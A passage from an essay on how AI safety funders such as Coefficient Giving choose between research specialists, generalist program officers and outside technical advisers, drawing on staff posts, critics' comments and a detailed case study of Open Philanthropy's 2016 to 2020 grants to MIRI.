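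The colleague's comment supports hiring specialists all the more because Nadeau had already done interpretability research and been on the team for a year when Mendel arrived. If Mendel still made a large difference to interpretability grants, then one person with research experience in a subfield may not be enough to cover it. A team would need a great many researchers to know every area this well.

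### A critic who wants other researchers

The critic who commented on Mendel's post agrees that grantmakers' knowledge limits what they fund, but thinks Coefficient Giving has been hiring people with the wrong knowledge. After three calls with the organisation, the critic concluded that it could fund the projects favoured by people with "strong technical models of the hard parts of alignment". The critic says it mostly doesn't because most of its grantmakers don't have those models.

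The critic doesn't think staff are unwilling to learn. Most people who talk to a grantmaker want money for a particular project, which makes it hard for the grantmaker to treat the conversation as a chance to learn. The people who could teach grantmakers are also often bad at describing empirical research in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers may get frustrated and give their arguments too little weight. This is a reason to hire such people as well as consult them, since an employee could have the same conversations without asking for a grant. The critic guesses, without having calculated it, that one well-chosen grantmaker would roughly double the money that the funder directs really well.

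The comment refers to an earlier post criticising almost every grantmaker in the field, probably *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, judging by its content and timing. The reviewer had maintained a list of AI safety funders for several years, helped projects raise about $2 million in total, and looked briefly through about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants. Funders in the review had given money to some of the projects the reviewer had helped and to some of the reviewer's friends.

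The review praises Open Philanthropy's transparency and some of its grants for building the field and helping people change careers, and concludes that its giving probably does more good than harm. But it argues that too much money goes to evaluations, interpretability, and academics whose work couldn't carry over to a superintelligent system, partly because Open Philanthropy relies on visible marks of quality. It mainly recommends funding what it calls actual alignment work and hiring some of the "very rare people who can evaluate conceptual research on technical merit". It argues that credentials are a poor substitute for that judgment because the best conceptual researchers often don't have them.

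The writer's praise for the Survival and Flourishing Fund complicates this argument. The writer thinks the fund pays for most of the work that looks really useful, yet it relies on temporary evaluators who, according to Scott Alexander, decide largely by common sense. These evaluators may happen to include people with the right technical models, or good grants to organisations may depend less on such models than the writer believes. The writer does see a weakness in how the fund handles individuals, because assessing dozens of them takes a lot of technical reading. Research knowledge may therefore matter most for small grants to unknown people, who have no organisational record to examine.

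### Empirical and conceptual researchers

The critic and Mendel's colleague both want people with research knowledge, but they would probably disagree about whom to hire. Some researchers do empirical work, some do conceptual work, and some do both. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models, such as training a model to deceive and checking whether a detector catches it. Conceptual researchers use mathematics or philosophical argument to work out what would make a far more capable system safe, and what could go wrong that nobody can test yet.

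Many empirical researchers expect that techniques developed on today's models will at least help to control the next ones, and that those models can then help with alignment research. Many conceptual researchers think the decisive problems appear only once a system is much more capable than people. They doubt that a weaker AI could safely solve those problems for people who can't state them precisely. In a discussion under *Almost nobody is funded to figure out what work would solve*, one participant considered the hard parts apparent. Another replied that many empirical researchers disagree, and also thought that researchers now avoid the hard parts mostly by moving into empirical work.

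*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, explains how funders could unintentionally make this worse. In its example, a researcher named Alice works on a hard problem, realises she is making no progress and changes to technical governance. Another researcher, Bob, works on something easier, produces small but tangible results and keeps his funding, though he hasn't worked on any problem that is likely to matter. The funders can be right that Alice has no results to show, but over time more researchers like Bob remain in the field.

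An officer who knew Alice's subject might see that she had ruled out two plausible approaches and deserved another year. But a bad idea could also explain her lack of results, and a fellow theorist might be too patient with her. Empirical proposals usually give an officer something to check, such as a baseline, a control or a result on a new model, and a literate outsider can often check it. Conceptual proposals offer fewer such checks, so the funder depends more on the officer's own understanding and is less likely to discover that the officer was wrong.

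The invented $400,000 proposal for a probe that detects deception shows how much this could affect a decision. An interpretability researcher might ask for better controls and then recommend the grant. A conceptual theorist might expect a superintelligent system to represent its plans in ways that a probe trained on today's models would miss. The theorist might then reject the proposal no matter how good the controls were, and prefer to give the money to two mathematicians who want to define when an AI system could safely trust a more capable successor. The interpretability researcher could check their proofs, but might see no reason to think the definition would ever apply to a real model.

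Mendel's colleague counts the additional interpretability grants as a clear gain. But according to the review, the same funder already overemphasised interpretability, so the reviewer might count some of those grants as a loss. The reviewer would probably prefer the theory grants, depending on the theory. "Hire researchers" is therefore incomplete advice, because the funder must also choose which researchers to hire, and that choice commits it to a view about where the danger lies.

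The critic cares about how well a person understands the problem, so "researcher" may be the wrong word for what they want. Research experience doesn't guarantee that understanding, and some people develop it without doing research. *An Opinionated Review*, for example, calls Zvi Mowshowitz's technical models exceptional, though he is known for writing about AI and not for alignment research.

Coefficient Giving has also changed since these complaints. Its 2026 grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute is meant to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, which suggests it is somewhat willing to fund work far from ordinary machine learning experiments. The critic might still object to the problems the mathematicians choose.

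### Objections and replies

Researchers tend to favour the approach they know. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability has had good reasons to think it promising, and probably has friends who work on it. As a program officer, that person can write the call for proposals, encourage applicants and recommend grants, so a mistake in their view of the field could affect all three.

Supporters of hiring researchers can reply that generalists have leanings too. An officer who can't judge an argument may favour famous universities, confident applicants or projects with attractive charts. A funder could also hire researchers from rival schools, which would at least make their disagreements visible. That is a good answer for a large team but a weak one for a team of three. The writer of the review seems to take the risk seriously. When Manifund, which gives selected people budgets to distribute,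 asked for better candidates, the writer named eight. One criterion was that, as far as the writer knew, they weren't focused purely on their own research agendas.

A specialist may also find the best projects in one area without asking whether the area deserves the money. A participant in the discussion of *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argued that people put much more work into finding the best opportunities within an area than into comparing areas, and that grantmakers should worry that their borderline grants are worse than obvious ones in other areas. Mendel's colleague would presumably answer that nobody can properly compare an area with others until someone understands it. That seems right, but the person who understands it shouldn't be the only one to make the comparison.

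Mendel himself acknowledges that good researchers can be bad grantmakers. His post doesn't list the qualities that have ruled out some strong applicants, but he mentions that he had to adapt to having a manager and to doing many things simply because they had to get done, after years of working at random hours on whatever interested him. He says the team wants people who "could succeed in a research career", so it is looking for research ability more than a list of papers. Few people have both that ability and the other skills the job requires, and are also willing to leave research.

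Mendel's reply is to divide the work. On large grants with both technical and organisational questions, he often works with a generalist, who might check whether the grantee has a healthy board while he considers whether its research agenda is promising. He says Coefficient Giving has many generalist grantmakers and few technical specialists, so his colleagues try to use the specialists' time efficiently. This answers the objection for large grants, but it requires two people. It also implies that a funder needs generalists, and that researchers have an advantage in only part of the investigation.

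Hiring a researcher as a program officer also means losing the research they would have done. Mendel doesn't expect to publish any papers in the foreseeable future. His colleague thinks he has obviously had far more impact on interpretability and theory as a grantmaker, having funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. If even a few of those projects are as good as what Mendel would have done himself, the move was worthwhile. But nobody can observe the papers he didn't write, and the colleague has an interest in the comparison. An officer's knowledge may also go out of date. Mendel still reads papers and talks to leading researchers, but says he has less time for the low-level details.

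The critic hopes to avoid this loss through regranting, in which a funder gives researchers a budget to distribute while they keep their jobs. The critic sent Coefficient Giving about ten names and found that many of them didn't want to leave research or other work entirely, but would be interested in such a programme. But according to *An Opinionated Review*, several of the Manifund regrantors with the best technical models didn't seem to make many grants. In its reply, Manifund disputed the writer's opinions of some other regrantors, but agreed that they were less active than it would like. They had made many of their grants in the last months of the year, as the programme ended.

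## The case for hiring generalists

Holden Karnofsky set out an early version of the case for generalists in October 2014, when Open Philanthropy had made only a few grants. In GiveWell's *Expert philanthropy vs. broad philanthropy*, he wondered whether a funder could do as well by working on many more causes and knowing less about each. He observed that nearly every major foundation with its own staff employs people who work on a single cause, such as criminal justice policy, and who usually arrive with a strong background in it or become experts on the job. He thought this made a great deal of sense, because an officer who knows a field's people, literature and problems can better judge each new opportunity there.

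### Karnofsky's argument for breadth

Karnofsky argued that grantees will always know more about their work than the funder. If grantees are the experts, a funder's in-house expertise partly duplicates theirs, and it may tempt staff to push grantees towards the funder's own theory of the problem. The best funder might be one who picks qualified people in an important field, supports them and otherwise stays out of their way. He accepted that picking them is harder without deep knowledge, but argued that an outsider can learn about someone's reputation and past accomplishments, and that even an expert will remain very uncertain.

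He also thought that a few grants might matter far more than the rest. If perhaps 10% of a funder's grants produce 90% of its impact, looking across many fields for potentially outstanding grantees may be worth more than making fine distinctions within a narrow one, depending on how much accuracy the funder loses by spreading out. Some opportunities also cut across fields, so an officer who knows only one field can't judge the whole opportunity. And some fields offer too few grants to occupy a full-time specialist.

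A funder could act on this by making a few big bets on an issue, paying only for neglected parts of it, giving alongside a larger funder, or following a trusted adviser's recommendations, as Open Philanthropy had largely done with its grants on labour mobility.

Karnofsky gave two examples. The philanthropist Ed Scott started at least four organisations that Ruth Levine of the Hewlett Foundation considered excellent, including a think tank, the Center for Global Development. Levine thought they did better because he let go of them. The Sandler Foundation helped found several prominent organisations without keeping long-term specialists on its staff. It investigated causes deeply, one at a time, looked for excellent leaders, and gave them flexible support for years without repeatedly revising the terms.

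We can't infer from these examples how often a hands-off funder backs the wrong founder, because Karnofsky chose them for having gone well. He said he knew relatively little about either funder. He was writing mainly about policy, and he called the idea worth experimenting with but didn't want it to be Open Philanthropy's only model.

Karnofsky's generalists also differ from the ones AI safety funders hire, because he was comparing people who work on one cause with people who work on many. Coefficient Giving's governance officers work on AI full time, so in his terms they are specialists, or soon will be, whatever they studied. His claim that a funder can choose good people without knowing as much as those people do still applies to these officers.

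### Early-career hires and the search for founders

Luke Muehlhauser gives more recent evidence from AI safety. He wrote in May 2026 that, within 18 months of joining, the four officers he had hired during or soon after their studies had all "moved tons of money" and contributed to the team's strategy.

Catherine Brewer, almost certainly one of the four, describes the same kind of start in *A personal take on why (and why not) to work on AI*. In her first year she came up with and wrote a call for proposals on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Colleagues at a similar stage took sole charge of several complicated grants of more than $10 million each, or argued for a new funding area and then wrote its strategy. She forms her views mostly by talking and arguing with experts and putting together what they tell her. So a newcomer can write a technical call for proposals, at least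 in an area with plenty of researchers to ask.

This is decent evidence that people without research careers can quickly do the job to their manager's satisfaction, but much weaker evidence about the quality of their grants. Muehlhauser had hired the four himself and was recruiting more people when he praised them, and an officer can move a lot of money into mediocre projects. He also can't show what a researcher would have done in the same job, and Jake Mendel's case for specialists lacks this comparison too.

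In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026), another of the four, explains why the work might suit a generalist. He guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient Giving on things other than grants, such as advising grantees on strategy, making introductions and writing internal memos. He lists a preference for breadth over depth among the signs that someone would fit the job, along with good judgment of people and an eye for gaps. Officers have broad mandates and must defer to others a fair amount. Someone who wants six months alone with a research question would probably be unhappy. Yet Hazell thinks people with technical safety skills who are mostly considering research especially underrate grantmaking, and he believes expertise in a subject such as information security can make an officer much better at creating projects in it. He would presumably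 welcome a researcher who also had the general skills.

A funder can't simply hire dozens of graduates either. Muehlhauser says his team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Hazell points out that a manager can review a researcher's paper before it comes out, but a busy manager may struggle to check the judgments behind a grant.

Muehlhauser expected most of the staff time his team gained in the spring 2026 hiring round to go into developing strategy and active grantmaking. Abbey Chaver, the AI security officer who used to be a product manager, approaches this work much as she did her old job. She defines a problem, works out solutions with technical experts and then picks the most necessary work. She told Coefficient Giving that this approach suits security especially well because many of the problems there are straightforward matters of execution. Another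 grantmaker says she worked closely with Heron, a group that builds up the AI security field, on a shortlist of pressing problems and new programmes to address them. Chaver studied computer science, so she is an example only of what a technically literate person can do without research experience.

Active grantmaking is in tension with Karnofsky's essay. He wanted funders to trust grantees and stay out of their way, while Muehlhauser's team decides what organisation the field needs before the grantee has thought of it. The two approaches are compatible if the funder leaves the grantee to run the organisation after the launch, as Scott did. But an officer who supplies the original idea can't rely on the grantee's greater knowledge to make that idea good, so the officer needs to understand the problem better than Karnofsky's hands-off funder would.

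### The comparison with biosecurity

Biosecurity is also a technical field where a badly chosen project could cause harm. Yet Coefficient Giving says that many of the best grantmakers on its biosecurity team had no background in biology.

The team's work may explain this. It funds protective equipment, outbreak detection, policy and field-building, and often helps launch organisations in these areas. Chris Bakerlee, who has a doctorate in biology, described how he investigated a proposed fellowship on AI and biosecurity. He tested the applicants' assumption that the area was short of people, checked their record with colleagues, considered how the programme could do harm, and suggested changes to its structure. He made the grant in just under two months. A careful person who had never worked in a laboratory could probably have done most of this work.

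But experts agree more in biosecurity than in AI safety. If an officer asks five engineers whether a respirator filters out a virus, they will probably give roughly the same answer, whereas five alignment researchers asked whether interpretability will make a superintelligent system safe may give five different answers, and the officer must then choose among them. The biosecurity team's exception for work where AI and biology meet, which is its closest work to AI safety, also suggests that generalists do best where the technical aims are fairly settled.

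### Scott Alexander and the temporary evaluators

Scott Alexander asked in a comment on Muehlhauser's post about the shortage of grantmakers whether the job was really so hard. Alexander had been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him on its main track. He argued that if the fund's temporary evaluators do well with common-sense models, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if they do harm, the fund should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient Giving was urgently seeking grantmakers and good organisations still lacked money. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, a centre for AI journalism.

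Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why an organisation he rated highly might still need money:

- It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving.
- Extra spending might do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's threshold.
- It might have found a use for more money only after its last grant.
- It might be waiting for staff to investigate it.

He added that outsiders sometimes don't know about a large grant that Coefficient Giving has just approved, and that private information made him doubt some of the fund's grantees. He also argued that active grantmaking is slower work than the fund's. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the past year.

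Only some of this supports hiring. More grantmakers could clear a queue or look again at a grantee whose plans had grown. They wouldn't help an organisation that wanted a different funder, or make a project more valuable. The difference in information might also have a cheaper remedy than hiring. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these reasons applied to each applicant.

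Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, compared the common-sense approach in practice to blitz chess. He had well over 100 applications to consider, and about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most applications once, and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone about the ones he investigated. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a big accomplishment. He acknowledged that this favoured insiders.

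An evaluator from the 2026 round was more critical. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the evaluator reports reading no application in full and working far longer than the 30 hours the fund had asked for. The evaluator also says that many of the others lacked experience or didn't know enough about grantmaking, and that they paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money or whether Good Ventures would fund the applicant anyway. The fund's operators disputed some details, while another evaluator from the same round endorsed the post. The critic still thought the fund was "substantially net-positive" and that its decisions probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same money.

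That estimate is one person's guess, but if it is about right, Alexander's choice between easy and harmful leaves out the most likely possibility, that quick judgments do a lot of good and also waste a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Losing up to half the value of that total would be a pity, but losing up to half the value of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI and biosecurity in 2026 would easily justify a larger staff.

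The fund also makes smaller grants than Alexander had in mind. No organisation on its published 2025 list received much more than $2 million. Four of his five were on it, with about $2.75 million between them, and over half of that depended on their raising matching donations. The process also limits the damage a bad evaluator can do, because the donor, Jaan Tallinn, decides how much weight to give each one. The evaluators aren't all generalists. In 2025 they included Nate Soares, who has done alignment research for many years.

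Alexander has the better argument about established organisations. Nobody needs to have published research to see that METR or MATS does useful work, and Coefficient Giving could probably clear part of its queue with temporary evaluators like the fund's. Funders may already be moving that way, as Hazell commented in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, they were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

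Muehlhauser has the better argument about everything else, because success at choosing among applicants is weak evidence that someone can design an organisation and find a person to lead it. However, he justified the new posts by active grantmaking, and he offered little evidence that it works beyond saying that his team had had "strong success". Aaron Scher replied that he would want much more evidence before joining, since field-building is usually very hard. Another commenter, Buhl, who had done some work on launching organisations, thought it usually better to found one yourself than to get other people to found a couple, because it is hard to convey a vision. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish.

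Alexander and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much time and context the ordinary job takes, but neither claimed that it requires research experience. A funder could therefore agree with either and still hire generalists.

### Governance and field-building

Karnofsky's first premise holds up well in governance. The head of a policy organisation in Washington will know which congressional staff would take a meeting, so a funder doesn't need to. A program officer can ask those staff whether the organisation's work was useful. The staff may be too polite to criticise it, and policy groups often claim credit for laws that would have passed anyway. But checking such claims takes contacts and scepticism more than technical training.

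A generalist with firm opinions about which bill Congress should pass can interfere with a grantee as easily as a researcher can. Funding the wrong institution can also be an expensive mistake. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That grant depended partly on a forecast of how OpenAI would behave as it grew, and a machine learning researcher would have had no obvious advantage in making that forecast.

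Searching widely also makes sense. Hazell found that even a week of shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities in an area that nobody on the team had properly examined. If the first week in a new area is worth more than the fiftieth in an old one, a funder should want officers who are willing to switch areas. Policy opportunities also often span several issues. Karnofsky was particularly interested in strengthening networks of people who shared the funder's values. An officer who followed only one policy area could easily misjudge such networks.

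But searching doesn't always turn up enough projects. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his team had been looking for right-of-centre policy opportunities for years, and that promising projects were scarcer than money. Somebody would have to create those projects, and an officer who knew conservative politics well would probably do it better than a generalist. So governance work sometimes needs specialists, but often they need to know politics or, as with the China post, a language and country. Technical knowledge matters for a smaller group of projects, such as ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement on AI.

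The best example in favour of generalists probably comes from field-building. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, then a side project of students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. According to Alexander Berger, whom Hazell quotes, the programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. A funder in 2019 had to judge whether the students were capable and whether good engineers would come. It didn't need to settle which alignment research was most promising, because the programme could bring in researchers to advise the fellows. Berger chose the example because it succeeded, and the alumni figure comes from MATS itself, but the grant is close to what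 Karnofsky had in mind, which was a small, early bet on people with a very large return.

### Technical research

In technical research, too, grantees usually know more than the funder. Jason Gross knew far more about verification than Mendel did, and Theorem still benefited from the grant. But trusting experts helps less when they disagree about which problems matter, as empirical and conceptual researchers often do. The funder then has to decide who is right, or divide the money between them without knowing.

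Technical expertise matters less when the grantee is a laboratory with a long record. A generalist can read outside opinions of its past work, check that its leaders are managing its growth, and ask what it would do with twice the money. For a large renewal, those may be the main questions. A generalist is also less likely to push a grantee towards a favourite method. But a generalist may not notice when a grantee's method has stopped working, or when a failed experiment has taught the field something important.

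The argument about outstanding grants is at least as plausible for research as for policy, since a single new idea could be worth more than a hundred competent papers. But a wide search helps only if the officer recognises the idea. Mowshowitz found it hard to back "a bunch of abstract math on the chance it is world changing", even though the reviewer who criticised so many funders thinks his technical models are exceptional. When he was short of time, he relied on people he trusted and results he could check, and researchers with an unfamiliar idea and no track record can offer neither.

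Coefficient Giving has looked for technical projects it might be missing. In a forum comment written when Ajeya Cotra was still making technical grants, Favaloro said that the team had been somewhat surprised by how few excellent grants it found that were ready to fund, and that difficulty hiring technical grantmakers had held the programme back. If there really were few, more generalists reading applications would have added little, and the funder needed people who could draw out better proposals. Alternatively, there may have been good projects that the searchers didn't recognise. Either explanation weakens the case for hiring generalists to make grants in technical research.

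Karnofsky's remaining premises support hiring generalists somewhat more strongly. Formal verification belongs to both cybersecurity and AI safety, and a specialist in either might undervalue it. Many research areas are also too small to keep one specialist busy. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals covered 21 research areas when the team had about three grantmakers, so each officer must have been close to a generalist on many of the proposals they read. An interpretability researcher can judge a theory proposal better than a housing policy expert can, but perhaps still not well.

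Suppose two unknown mathematicians ask for $300,000 to define when an AI system could safely trust a more capable successor. A generalist could call their former supervisors, learn that they are brilliant and reliable, and check that the budget is sensible. None of this would show whether their definition was likely to apply to a real system. The generalist would have to ask someone who understood the problem and, if two such people disagreed, work out which to believe.

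## The case for relying on outside technical advisers

A funder can have a small staff decide where the money goes and pay outside advisers to assess proposals the staff can't judge themselves. Researchers can advise for a few days a year without giving up research, so the field loses less research than when a funder hires them. A funder can also ask a logician about one proposal and an interpretability researcher about the next, whereas an employee who knows one subfield has to assess proposals from every subfield. But the staff still have to choose whom to ask and decide what to do when the advisers disagree.

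The fullest public example is Open Philanthropy's series of grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This non-profit, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was among the first organisations to write about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to highly theoretical research, which it called Agent Foundations. MIRI worked outside universities, on problems that often belonged to no academic field, so Open Philanthropy could find few people clearly qualified to assess it.

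### How the funder reviewed MIRI in 2016

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the funder's request, it leaned towards work by newer employees, because a large grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should think it as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The fifth was about how a program could reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

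Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, divided the questions between outside academics and the funder's own technical advisers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which Beckstead explained the plan to MIRI, which Soares ran at the time. The academics would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of the mathematical problem. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a logician can check a proof without an opinion about AI.

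The four advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student did the outside reviews. Three of the papers had two outside reviewers, but the paper on self-reasoning programs had only one, because the staff struggled to find anyone with the right background. That reviewer estimated, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately.

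The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, was still unpublished, and MIRI asked the funder to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to AI safety, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. After the reviews, Beckstead, Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a whole day to discuss them. Beckstead separately asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget, questions a generalist can handle.

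### What MIRI predicted

Before he sent out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict what the reviewers would think, so that the funder could better interpret the results. Soares warned that he hadn't thought hard about his numbers. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with the opinions they gave.

| Paper | Forecast: good / middling / bad | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning in a theorem prover | 10% / 65% / 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
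| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One liked the general area but not the problems chosen, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Asymptotic convergence | 8% / 57% / 35% | One found problems in the main proof, and the other thought the paper added very little |
| Optimal predictors (unfinished draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

MIRI also told the funder that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, disappointing reviews were weak evidence against the work. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of valuable work of this kind and 90% of worthless work. A funder that initially thought the two equally likely should then lower its estimate that the work is valuable only from 50% to 47% after a disappointing review.

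Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had given a reason to expect a bad review. He thought the techniques people would eventually use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He may be right, but a funder can't give this argument much weight, because any applicant could use it to excuse a bad review. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI and other safety researchers.

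The forecasts were also least accurate where the reviewer was most favourable. Soares gave the self-reasoning paper a one-in-ten chance of a good reception, but its outside reviewer called it an important milestone. So an outsider with the right background could admire MIRI's work, though the funder had trouble finding one.

One outside reviewer also reported several problems in the proof of the asymptotic convergence result's main theorem, but suspected that MIRI could fix them with considerable effort. Soares, who had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found the result incorrect, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. A program officer without training in probability theory would almost certainly have missed these problems.

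### The verdict and the $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work the funder might support. After discussion with the advisers, it compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year.

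The advisers mainly doubted the work's relevance. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading systems use deep learning, so the advisers seem to have worried about the right scenario. Their judgment of technical quality was less reliable, since both advisers who read the self-reasoning paper wrote that they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit. Both also doubted that the problem would matter for practical AI systems, but one rated the work about as promising as other safety research and the other rated it less promising than usual.

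Soares thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. A professor of computer science can't settle either question by reading the papers. Empirical and conceptual alignment researchers disagree in much the same way, and four conceptual researchers would probably have rated the same five results more highly. Open Philanthropy's choice of advisers therefore partly determined the verdict.

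The four advisers also didn't agree completely. Christiano was the most optimistic, and he had been thinking about the subject the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that his relative optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. But people who spend years on a subject tend to be those who found it promising in the first place, so long experience may also come with a bias. The staff couldn't easily tell which explanation was right, but one reason they gave MIRI some money was the chance that Christiano was seeing something the others had missed.

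Most of the other reasons weren't technical. The funder valued MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, wanted more variety in the field, and felt that MIRI deserved something for the time its senior staff had put into the review. Even after input from twelve reviewers and a day-long meeting, the size of the grant was still a matter of judgment for the funder's staff. They thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that would best signal their attitude.

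### One enthusiastic reviewer, then a committee

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as in 2016. It gave two main reasons. It had made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction, the result that only Dewey and Christiano had assessed in 2016.

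The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted that description as well and was as excited about MIRI's research. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but the review made it more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

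This is a defensible way to weigh disagreement. If a few grants produce most of a funder's impact, as Karnofsky argued, one excellent judge's excitement may matter more than several other people's mild doubts. Averaging the scores would have hidden that judge's excitement.

But a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find one who is enthusiastic. If each reviewer independently has a one-in-ten chance of loving a mediocre result, a funder that consults twelve has about a 72% chance of finding at least one who loves it. Few people have this reviewer's qualifications, which makes it less likely that the funder found the reviewer this way. It would be even less likely if the funder had decided beforehand which qualifications would count, but it isn't clear whether it did.

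By 2019 the funder had gone beyond asking for advice. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the combined judgments of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of that year's grant, while the funder's own view of the pros and cons of supporting MIRI was much the same as before. The grant came to $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. A further grant of about $7.7 million in 2020 brought the four general support grants to roughly $14.6 million. MIRI's funding thus grew by a large amount after a sceptical technical review, and in 2019, at least, the funder didn't attribute the new money to a better opinion of the research.

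The 2016 review also took a lot of staff time. At 100 hours per grant, one person working on nothing else could assess about 20 grants a year. That was reasonable for a decision about $3 million and a whole approach to AI safety, but a team of three that gives away $150 million a year can't do it often. The review covered only finished work, and nobody asked the reviewers what research organisation ought to exist instead.

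### How a non-expert can recognise an expert

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that money can't buy expertise the buyer is unable to recognise. He says there are probably people who know which presidential orders would efficiently raise economic output, but the president can't distinguish them from the millions who wrongly claim to know, many of them sincerely. Jeff Bezos could perhaps cure cancer in five years by spending a billion dollars in the right way, but he has the same difficulty finding the person who knows how.

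Wentworth's argument, which implies that even a large advisory budget would help a generalist little, doesn't fully apply to AI safety funders, because it is sometimes much easier to check an answer than to find it. An officer who could never have invented a method for detecting deception can still see whether it beats a simpler method on a fair test. The argument is strongest where no such test exists, as with the advisers' opinion that MIRI's problems wouldn't arise in practice.

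In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what a novice can reasonably do when two experts disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. A novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them in judging the experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. The MIRI grants show how much each kind can help a funder.

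A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can see how the expert responds to objections. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some sign that the first knows more. Soares published replies to 24 passages from the reviews. For example, one reviewer had asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard forecasting algorithm, and he answered that the paper constructs a case in which that algorithm fails. A careful outsider could at least confirm that the paper discusses such a case. But the exchange ends with Soares's replies, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the reviewer had a good answer. Soares also said that his answer to the larger question, why MIRI had chosen these problems, relied partly on mathematical intuitions that are really difficult to pass on to someone else. Dewey's 100 hours hadn't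 been enough to convince the funder.

Agreement among experts is more useful, provided they have reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a first adviser, X, says a research agenda is unpromising. Call that claim H. A second adviser, Y, then says the same. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

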